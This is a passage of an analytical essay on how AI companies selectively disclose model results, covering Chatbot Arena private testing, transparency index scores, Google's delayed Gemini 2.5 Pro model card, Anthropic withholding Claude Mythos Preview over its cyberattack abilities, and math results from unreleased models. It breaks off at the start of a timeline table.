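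The two groups also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues described private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena replied that the policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. The paper discloses that many of its authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. A policy open to everyone can still mostly benefit companies that can afford to build 27 variants. Those companies also receive more of the users' requests and votes, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to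 the leaderboard.

#### What the leaderboard changed

The operators responded with new rules on 27 May 2025. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena would mark its score as "provisional" until users had cast 2,000 votes after release. By 30 April 2026 the site had dropped the threshold of ten. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it now marks the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Another rule addresses the Llama 4 problem by requiring a company that launches a model early on Arena to confirm in writing that the version there is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ.

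Arena has not adopted the strongest recommendations from Singh and colleagues, which were to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on variants, such as three at a time. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its score stabilises. The number of variants is limited only by what Arena's system can handle. Even a limit of three would leave an expected excess of about 8 points in the example with a 10-point error, so publishing all the scores would help more.

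Arena also has commercial interests. According to *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, by the investment research firm Sacra, some of the companies Arena ranks also pay it for private evaluations. This doesn't show that anyone can buy a better rank, but it gives Arena a reason to keep private testing attractive.

### More about capabilities than risks

Companies are also selective about which subjects they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, rates how much 13 AI companies disclose about their main models. It scores them on 100 indicators worth one point each, including training data, electricity use, safety tests and the number of users. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people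 scored every indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then challenge their scores or provide more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average had been 58 in 2024, but the researchers had since replaced or changed all but nine of the indicators and made some stricter, which may explain part of the fall.

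| | Capabilities | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Average share of indicators met** | 40% | 32% |
| **Companies that tested before release and published the results at release** | 12 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| **Companies that published enough for outsiders to repeat the tests** | 2 of 13 | 1 of 13 |

The gap between 40% and 32% is modest and rests on only nine indicators. The difference in what companies published at release is much more striking. Every company except Midjourney published capability results with its model, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk results. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability scores help companies sell their models, while reports of risks could expose them to lawsuits. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the pattern.

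Companies vary a good deal, however. Anthropic and OpenAI each met 60% of the risk indicators but only 25% of the capability ones, partly because publishing a score earned only one of the four capability points. No company earned the point for disclosing how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers of almost any launch announcement in the index could see the model's score but not whether it had been trained on the questions.

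The low scores are also evidence against unravelling. If customers treated every omission as bad news, companies would find it expensive to leave out more than half of the information the index covers. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored higher than the rest and took the top three places. This may be because business customers ask harder questions, though Wan and colleagues think the differences mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency.

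### The launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google was among the nine companies that did not publish risk results at release. The index had assessed Gemini 2.5. Google made the Pro version available to the public on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that Google claimed the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card. According to Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, the announcement did not contain the word "safety".

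Google had promised more than this. At the White House in July 2023, it and other companies agreed to publish reports, including safety test results, on major new models more powerful than any existing one. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul commitments allowed companies to withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

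On 2 April Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day its head of product for Gemini said there was no model card because the release was experimental, according to a timeline in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI. A six-page card appeared on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) quote an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". The card did not mention outside testers until Google revised it on 28 April, and the revised version did not name them. A longer report followed in June.

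That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of a breach of trust. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was among those that had tested Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

The "experimental" label is a weak excuse for the delay, because anyone could use the model and Google thought it finished enough to compare with its rivals. The usual arguments for secrecy don't explain it either, since anything in the card that could have helped criminals or competitors in March could still have helped them in April. If Google had finished its tests before the launch, as it said, the most likely explanation is that it hadn't finished writing them up and decided not to wait. This suggests that Google considered the benchmark scores essential to the launch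 and the safety report optional, though it doesn't necessarily mean Google was hiding bad results.

Other companies made similar choices around the same time. OpenAI released the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the tool itself, and published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Safety researchers criticised Meta's card for Llama 4 as too short. Google's timing seems to have improved since. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the Gemini 3 Pro card to 18 November 2025, the day the model launched.

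## Announcing a model while withholding it as too dangerous

A company that calls a model "too dangerous to release" is giving a reason for withholding it but also promoting its capabilities, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the statement is a warning or marketing.

OpenAI faced this suspicion in February 2019 over GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fluent text. OpenAI published a paper, some samples and a small version with 124 million weights. It withheld the full 1.5-billion-weight version because it feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full version in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although it had found that readers often judged the text credible and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

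The lack of misuse doesn't show whether the delay was necessary, since either a harmless model or a successful delay could explain it. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi considers OpenAI's caution reasonable for the time, because the company did not know what effect such text would have. Anthropic gave a much more specific reason in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not put the model on general sale. It feared attackers would use the model to break into the world's software.

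### How Anthropic announced Mythos Preview

The public first learned of the model on 26 March, when Fortune reported its existence after Anthropic accidentally left details in a database that anyone could read (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). After that, Anthropic could still decide how much to say about the model but could not keep its existence secret.

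Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) claims that AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use. According to the company, Mythos Preview had in a few weeks found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, even though automated tools had run the faulty line five million times.

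Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan for using the model defensively. It gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model to search for flaws in their own programs and in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source groups. After the preview period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

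Anthropic could not publish most of the flaws without helping attackers, so it described only some that developers had already repaired. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a description of the flaw. Nobody can feasibly work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had already written the description when it published the hash. This prevents a company from inventing discoveries afterwards, but it does not show that a flaw is serious or how many false alarms the model raised.

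The company also published a system card, its first for a model that it was not selling generally. Anthropic attributed the decision largely to the model's cybersecurity skills and limited partners to cybersecurity work. In a footnote, it stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing catastrophic risk, did not require it to withhold the model. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low and supported this conclusion with a separate risk report on misalignment. The decision looks more sincere because no rule forced Anthropic to give up the sales. But Anthropic was therefore not applying a published threshold that outsiders could have used to judge whether the model was dangerous enough to withhold.

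Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a few people in a private chat group had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group had guessed the model's location using information from an earlier breach at another company. They had been using the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic told reporters it was investigating and, according to The Next Web, had no evidence that the access extended beyond one vendor's systems. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The breach is a reason to doubt that withholding the model kept it away from attackers. It is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, since a company that sincerely believed its model was dangerous could still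 fail to secure it.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable was the same kind of model, with safeguards that stopped it from helping with risky cybersecurity requests. Vetted users got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer of these safeguards. Fable has been on sale since then, except for an interruption that began later that month, when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off both models.

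### The marketing charge

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared it to telling people that a bomb was about to fall on them and then adding "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". The $100 million in Anthropic's announcement was credit for its partners, not a price, but the joke rests on a serious argument:

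1. Saying that a model is too dangerous to release makes it sound more powerful than its rivals.
2. People who cannot use the model have to rely on examples that the company chose.
3. Those examples make the model look further ahead than it is.
4. The company gives up little, because it can still sell to large customers and release a safer version later.
5. So the announcement is better evidence of skilful marketing than of unusual danger.

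The announcement made the model sound powerful. Within hours, the US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called financial executives together to warn them about it, and several large banks then began testing it at the officials' urging. This response gave the model publicity that an ordinary advertising campaign does not get.

Altman was not a neutral critic, since his company competes with Anthropic and had just announced a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, that it would not release to the general public. But people with less at stake made similar complaints. Bruce Schneier and David Lie wrote in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, that Anthropic had shown the public a "highlight reel" of successes. They wanted to know how often Mythos had reported flaws that did not exist. Anthropic had said that security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's findings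 and agreed with its severity ratings 89% of the time, but that figure excludes any findings the company had not sent for review. If a model raises thousands of false alarms, skilled people have to sort through them, which makes the model less useful to both attackers and defenders.

Schneier and Lie called Anthropic's decision "evidence of seriousness". Their main objection was to a private company deciding alone which systems to defend first. They also doubted that about 50 organisations had enough expertise between them. An expert in medical devices or factory control systems might get dangerous results from Mythos that Anthropic's staff would never think to look for.

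Anthropic has since partly answered the question about false alarms. By May, outside security firms had checked 1,752 of the serious flaws that Mythos reported in open-source software and confirmed 90.6% of them, according to Techzine. Anthropic (2026) reports on a public dashboard that 94.2% of 6,376 findings had been confirmed as of 2 November. These are good rates, but Anthropic engaged the firms and prioritises the flaws that look most serious. More than 31,000 other candidates had not been reviewed this way. The dashboard also combines results from Mythos and other Claude models, so it cannot show how much better Mythos is than the others.

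#### Finding the same flaws with smaller models

Critics most often cited an experiment by Aisle, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reports giving eight small or cheap models the section of FreeBSD operating system code that contained one of Anthropic's showcase discoveries. All eight recognised the flaw. Only one fully explained the subtler flaw in OpenBSD, and another explained part of it.

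The result is less damaging to Anthropic than it sounds. Aisle's researchers picked out the relevant code for the models and in some cases hinted at what to look for, whereas Mythos had to search whole programs. Finding a flaw with that help doesn't show that a model could find it without. When the security company Semgrep gave several models the files containing the same two flaws without such hints, none found either.

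At a critic's suggestion, Aisle also showed six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs the model still reported a flaw. A model that reports flaws in almost any code would have passed the original test. Fort acknowledges that the experiments do not show small models finding and exploiting the flaw on their own, but he argues that cheap models can do much of the work once a well-designed system has narrowed the search. This is a plausible argument against the idea that defenders need Mythos, but it does not show that Mythos was ordinary.

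Other sceptics gave the experiment more weight than Aisle did. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, cited it alongside a similar report from the head of the AI company Hugging Face, as though they were separate findings. A reader pointed out that the second only described the first.

Newport's better argument is that the ability was not new. Anthropic had already said that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found more than 500 serious security flaws. On one cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Newport considered this solid, incremental progress. But Mythos also failed about half as many tasks as Opus 4.6, so it is hard to tell from these scores whether the improvement was alarming.

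### What the tests support

The UK government's AI Security Institute had access to Mythos Preview before its release and published its test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute began with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

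Each of those tasks tests a narrow skill, but a real attack requires many steps in a row. The Institute therefore built a 32-step simulation of an attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed to finish a separate simulation of an industrial control system.

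The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The model also started with access to the network. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

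The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. The Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the company simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the company simulation in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three successes and six could be luck. If nine successes fell at random among 20 attempts, the two groups of ten would differ by at least three about 37% of the time. The successes on the industrial simulation are better evidence that the newer version was stronger, because no model had finished that simulation before.

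The difference between the versions of Mythos Preview confused the public argument about withholding it. The Institute had compared GPT-5.5 with the early version, while The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Glasswing partners had the stronger one. Willison (2026) noted on 30 April that the Institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos. Because GPT-5.5 was already on general sale, this finding made Anthropic's caution seem excessive.

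Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tries to answer that question by combining about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, the partners' version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Several older benchmarks did not show the gap because both models scored close to the maximum.

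Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit flaws, not how well it can find them. Epoch found the evidence on finding flaws much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But companies were also spending far more on looking for flaws, partly because Anthropic had given them credits, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same ones. Mythos found one low-severity flaw in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked thoroughly.

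The security company XBOW tested the model independently and had similarly mixed findings. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the program's source code. XBOW called it "a major advance", but found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. An attacker with a limited budget might therefore have gained less from Mythos than its scores suggest.

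#### The Firefox fixes

The most impressive result from ordinary use came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that one Firefox release fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) called the figure "an extraordinary number". He also complained of a highlight reel that month.

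The comparison between Mythos's 271 flaws and Opus's 22 is not controlled, because Mozilla did not say that it had spent the same effort on both searches. But Opus searched first and presumably found some of the easier flaws, which makes Mythos's larger number more impressive. Mozilla judged Mythos as capable as the best human security researchers but had not seen it find any flaw that such a researcher could not have found.

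The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* adds that only three of the 271 flaws warranted entries in the main public register of vulnerabilities. That makes the total sound less alarming, but the register is a poor measure of how many flaws a developer has found in its own software, because one entry can cover several flaws and developers don't always request entries for those they find themselves. Mozilla, which was better placed than most to judge whether the fixes mattered, said that a single such flaw would have been a "red-alert" in 2025. However, it was working with Anthropic, so its enthusiasm is not entirely independent.

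The table compares Anthropic's main claims with the best public evidence for them.

| Claim about Mythos Preview | Best public evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| **It can carry out long attacks without human help** | Simulations by the AI Security Institute | Well, for weakly defended networks; unknown for others |
| **It exploits flaws much better than earlier models** | Epoch AI's index | Well |
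| **It finds flaws much better than earlier models** | Mozilla's 271 fixes, against one minor flaw in curl | Partly, since spending rose as well |
| **It found thousands of serious flaws** | Outside firms' checks of Anthropic's findings | Most of those checked are real, but some may be less serious than claimed |
| **General release would have been very harmful** | No direct evidence | Plausible, but untested |

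Only the last claim would justify withholding the model, and no test could confirm it unless the harm occurred. Epoch concluded that releasing such a model widely would probably force developers to patch flaws much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks. That is a serious burden, but milder than the most frightening predictions in the press.

### Did the delay give defenders time?

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Glasswing gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became widely available or reached malicious users. This answer to the accusation of marketing does not depend on Mythos being unique, since an early start would be more urgent if other companies were going to release similar models within months.

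The delay worked as Anthropic intended for Firefox. Mozilla has paid staff who can drop other work, and it can send an update straight to its users. Many open-source projects have only volunteers, and their fixes may not protect anyone until other companies add them to their products.

The figures for open-source software are much worse. In September, the security researcher Patrick Garrity found that only about 10% of the flaws Mythos had discovered had reached the disclosure stage, and that developers had fixed less than 1%, according to ThreatCluster's summary of a report in Dark Reading. Garrity also found that Mythos rated about 90% of the flaws highly severe, while the software's maintainers put the share closer to 60%.

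By 2 November the numbers had improved slightly. Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws, of which the company or its contractors had reported 5,087 (about 13%) to maintainers. Maintainers had fixed 629, about 12% of those reported and under 2% of all candidates.

The low share of all candidates fixed is partly misleading, because many may be false alarms, duplicates or too minor to fix. The total also excludes repairs that Glasswing partners made to their own private software. Slow maintainers are only part of the problem, because Mythos could also find flaws faster than people could check them and write them up. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers had come through that checking process. Anthropic says that it and its partners lack the capacity to report everything they have confirmed.

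The delay in reporting also explains why some early criticism now looks less convincing. CSO reported an earlier count by Garrity, who could attribute only one entry in the public register to Glasswing. By November, Anthropic's dashboard listed 230 such entries for its open-source programme, though that figure again covers all Claude models. The lack of public records in the first weeks was weak evidence that the flaws did not exist, because a responsible finder waits for a repair before publishing.

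The figures are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's decision to release Fable in June. If the purpose of withholding Mythos Preview was to let developers repair their software first, nine weeks was far too short for most open-source projects. By then, Anthropic was relying on Fable's safeguards to prevent misuse, not on defenders having finished their work. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, thought the cautious start was justified but asked why Anthropic would release Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous. A company can reasonably answer that safeguards make a model safer, but users can sometimes get around them.

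### How much the announcement should persuade anyone

Suppose an outsider knows only that a company has announced a model and is withholding it as too dangerous. How much should this change her view of whether the model is dangerous? The following numbers are invented to show the reasoning.

Suppose that 30% of the new models she might hear about are unusually dangerous. A company with a dangerous model announces that it is withholding it with probability 0.8. A company with an ordinary model does the same with probability 0.2, for the publicity. Out of 1,000 companies, 300 have dangerous models and 240 of those make the announcement. The other 700 have ordinary models, and 140 of them make it too. The chance that an announcement is true is therefore

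(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

The announcement has roughly doubled the outsider's estimate, but she should still expect more than a third of such claims to be false. Now suppose bluffing would hurt a company, so that one with an ordinary model does it with probability 0.05. Only 35 of the 700 bluff, and the estimate rises to 240 out of 275, or 0.87. If bluffing were so profitable that 80% of companies with ordinary models did it, her estimate would stay at 0.3, where it was before the announcement.

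A company gains from falsely claiming that a model is too dangerous to release only if the publicity is worth more than the lost sales. Suppose that withholding a model costs 80 in lost sales and brings publicity worth 30. A company with an ordinary model would lose 50 overall, so it releases the model. A company with a dangerous model also avoids 100 in expected lawsuits and reputational damage, so it gains 50 by withholding. In this example, only a company with a dangerous model has a reason to announce that it is withholding one.

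This may no longer hold if the company can sell the withheld model to selected customers. If those sales recover 60 of the lost 80, withholding an ordinary model costs only 20 and still brings publicity worth 30. Both companies then gain by withholding, so the announcement no longer shows which one has the dangerous model.

#### Was withholding cheap for Anthropic?

Several facts suggest that withholding the model cost Anthropic fairly little. The delay lasted only nine weeks, and Anthropic's own staff could use the model throughout. Its partners included a major bank and some of the world's largest technology companies, which could all become valuable customers. The $100 million in credits probably cost Anthropic less than that to provide, since companies normally charge more for computing than they pay for it. The later price of $25 per million input tokens was about three times what Anthropic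 now charges for Fable 5.2. A very large model is also expensive to run, so the company might have struggled to offer it to everyone at once.

Anthropic's May valuation came after it announced Mythos Preview and before it released Fable. The announcement drew enormous publicity at a useful time, and the news is unlikely to have put investors off.

Withholding the model also cost Anthropic business. For several weeks OpenAI could sell GPT-5.5 to ordinary customers while Anthropic kept its best model from them, and some of those customers may not have come back. Outsiders can't measure the loss. Anthropic's delay of the first Claude in 2022 is a more convincing sacrifice, because the company then had few other products to sell and did not publicise the model it was holding back.

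Later decisions fit both the safety explanation and the commercial one. In August, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available in Claude Security, a product that scans business customers' code. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they cannot give the model other instructions. Anthropic argues that this is safer than direct access, which seems right, since a list of repairs is harder to misuse than the model itself. The arrangement also lets the company sell a security product instead of access to a model. Stratechery's Thompson predicted this kind of move in June. He called the way Anthropic's safety policies keep helping its business "the most beautiful coincidence in the world", but he thinks the company sincerely believes its safety arguments.

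If he is right, we can't judge how dangerous Mythos was by whether Anthropic was sincere, because a company that benefits from thinking its model is dangerous may honestly overestimate the danger.

#### Warning people without advertising

By the time of the April announcement, Anthropic had been discussing Mythos with US officials and many partners had been using it for several weeks, so the people best placed to act already knew about it. The announcement was useful mainly to everyone else, including smaller companies, volunteer programmers and foreign governments, who learned that they might soon need to fix their software much faster.

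To warn software maintainers, Anthropic needed to explain what Mythos could do to software, give some evidence and say how to prepare. It also said that the model had the highest scores yet on a variety of coding tasks, and listed its future price. Maintainers could have prepared just as well without these details, which are useful mainly to someone thinking of buying the model. The announcement therefore advertised Mythos as well as warning about it, and the warning was largely accurate about what the model could do.

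Anthropic also let a government institute test the model before release, which made a bluff riskier. If the testers had found Mythos Preview no better than Opus 4.6, they could have reported that soon after the announcement, and the publicity would have made the embarrassment worse. A company with an ordinary model would have good reason to avoid such a test, even if it could easily afford nine weeks of lost sales.

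## Publicising results from models that stay inside the company

A company can also show what a model can do without letting any customer use it, by publishing something the model produced. Mathematics suits this well because a solution to a famous problem impresses people who can't follow it, and experts can check it without access to the model. It is also of very little use to criminals, unlike the software flaws that Anthropic had to conceal when it announced Mythos Preview.

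On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 points out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, which was enough for a gold medal. OpenAI had used three former medallists to grade the answers. It published the answers but no system card, and said little about the model except that it was a general-purpose reasoning system and that the company would not release anything as good at maths for several months. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, and the contest's official graders had marked its answers.

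The two companies disagreed about whether OpenAI had announced too soon. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company had waited because the Olympiad's board had asked AI companies not to announce until independent experts had verified the results and the students had enjoyed their success. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that an organiser had asked the company only to wait until after the closing ceremony, and that it had done so. Both accounts may be true, since OpenAI had not arranged official grading and might never have received the board's request. But by announcing first, OpenAI had the news to itself for two days, and that advantage gives any company a reason to announce a result before an independent expert has checked it.

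### From contest questions to open problems

In May 2026, OpenAI reported that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about points on a flat surface (OpenAI, 2026). Unlike the Olympiad problems, whose answers the examiners already knew, this problem had been unsolved.

Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014.

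OpenAI published the proof, an abridged version of the model's reasoning, and a companion paper by outside mathematicians. It did not name the model, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* noted that the public could not use it. In its announcement, the company said it had tried "a collection of Erdős problems" but did not say how many it failed to solve. It discussed risk only in general terms, mentioning the challenge of aligning very intelligent systems.

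Anthropic did something similar on 10 August with a result about the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved statement from 1859 about a function closely tied to how prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis says that certain points where the function equals zero all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised that minimum to 67.2%. The company published Claude's paper, a shorter note by two of its own mathematicians, and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. It said it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

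#### A race that began with a rumour

On 8 September OpenAI published another internal model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven "Millennium" problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a written proof and a Lean version that smooth motion can break down in a finite time.

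According to OpenAI, quoted in a blog post by Willison (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, so it set its model to work on all the open ones. The model produced its proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. At least some of the rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. The two had worked on related problems for almost a year and made a breakthrough on 15 August.

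OpenAI said the rumours were one reason it started, which is unusually direct evidence that rivals move faster once they learn what is possible. It also cited a sudden improvement in its model. Anthropic had not announced anything about this work, so a policy of making no announcements would not have prevented the race.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions. According to him, the company replied that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer the question about training. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reported that OpenAI denied any ties to the other researchers' work. Training began on 28 August, after the breakthrough, so Buckmaster's question was fair, but the timing is not evidence that OpenAI used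 his drafts. Outsiders can't determine whether it did while the model and its training data stay secret.

#### The October manuscripts

On 21 September, OpenAI's Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence announced that the same model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, and that the company was discussing how to inform mathematicians so that the field could prepare. OpenAI did not publish the solutions until 6 October. For those two weeks, a mathematician working on an open problem had no good way to know whether OpenAI had already solved it.

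OpenAI had asked several prominent mathematicians to form an advisory board. They instead set up an independent group, AGMAI, whose nine unpaid members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. The group surveyed mathematicians, received more than 600 replies, and published its advice on 29 September. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI asks AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on private models. It says companies that still do so should release significant results as soon as possible, in a repository they don't control, and should not use them to market their models. For each result, they should give the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. They should also say how they chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

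OpenAI followed some of this advice. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, from about 4,000 problems that the company gave the model. If each family represents one solved problem, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. Readers need to know the number of attempts, just as they need to know how many variants a company tested on Chatbot Arena. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a product anyone can pay for.

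OpenAI fell short of AGMAI's requests in other respects. It put the papers in its own repository, though it said it was looking for a community-run alternative. It published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but AGMAI had wanted one for every result. Some manuscripts had no Lean version, and OpenAI warned that these could have problems. It also rejected the main request, arguing that it needed to keep testing internal models on mathematics to build better tools for scientists. The announcement's only statement about the model's risks was that OpenAI was "working to responsibly release" it.

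Constantin reports that AGMAI's main worry is a "two-tier system" in which AI companies get ahead of the rest of the field. Publishing the results doesn't solve that problem, because a mathematician who reads 722 manuscripts may still be unable to ask the model about her own work. Releasing the model would help her, but it would also give everyone else any dangerous abilities it has, so fairness to mathematicians may conflict with safety.

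#### The proofs of November and December

Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof does not show that Anthropic's August prediction was wrong, because the prediction concerned only the techniques Claude used then, but the announcement came barely three months later. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that Alpöge shared a four-page statement and millions of lines of Lean code but had not yet written a formal paper. The work with Claude had produced more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge acknowledged that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

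*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that he had used an unreleased "research" version of Claude. News reports from that day describe the proof in some detail but mention no system card or other account of the model.

The announcement came one day after Anthropic's shares began trading. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge made the discovery late the previous Sunday and messaged Dario Amodei to ask whether he could announce it. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" but said he could not bear to wait, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026). Anthropic did not reply to a reporter's request for comment. The dates alone don't show the reason for the announcement's timing.

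More proofs soon followed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which calculations are hard, and that both included Lean versions. On 4 December OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology, the study of shapes. The main result has a Lean proof, according to the news site GeekRadar.

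### A proof in May and a safety account in July

Lean can check that a proof is correct, but readers can't tell from the proof how the model behaved while working on it. For the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture, OpenAI provided that information two months after the proof, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| **20 May 2026** | OpenAI announces that an internal model has disproved the conjecture |
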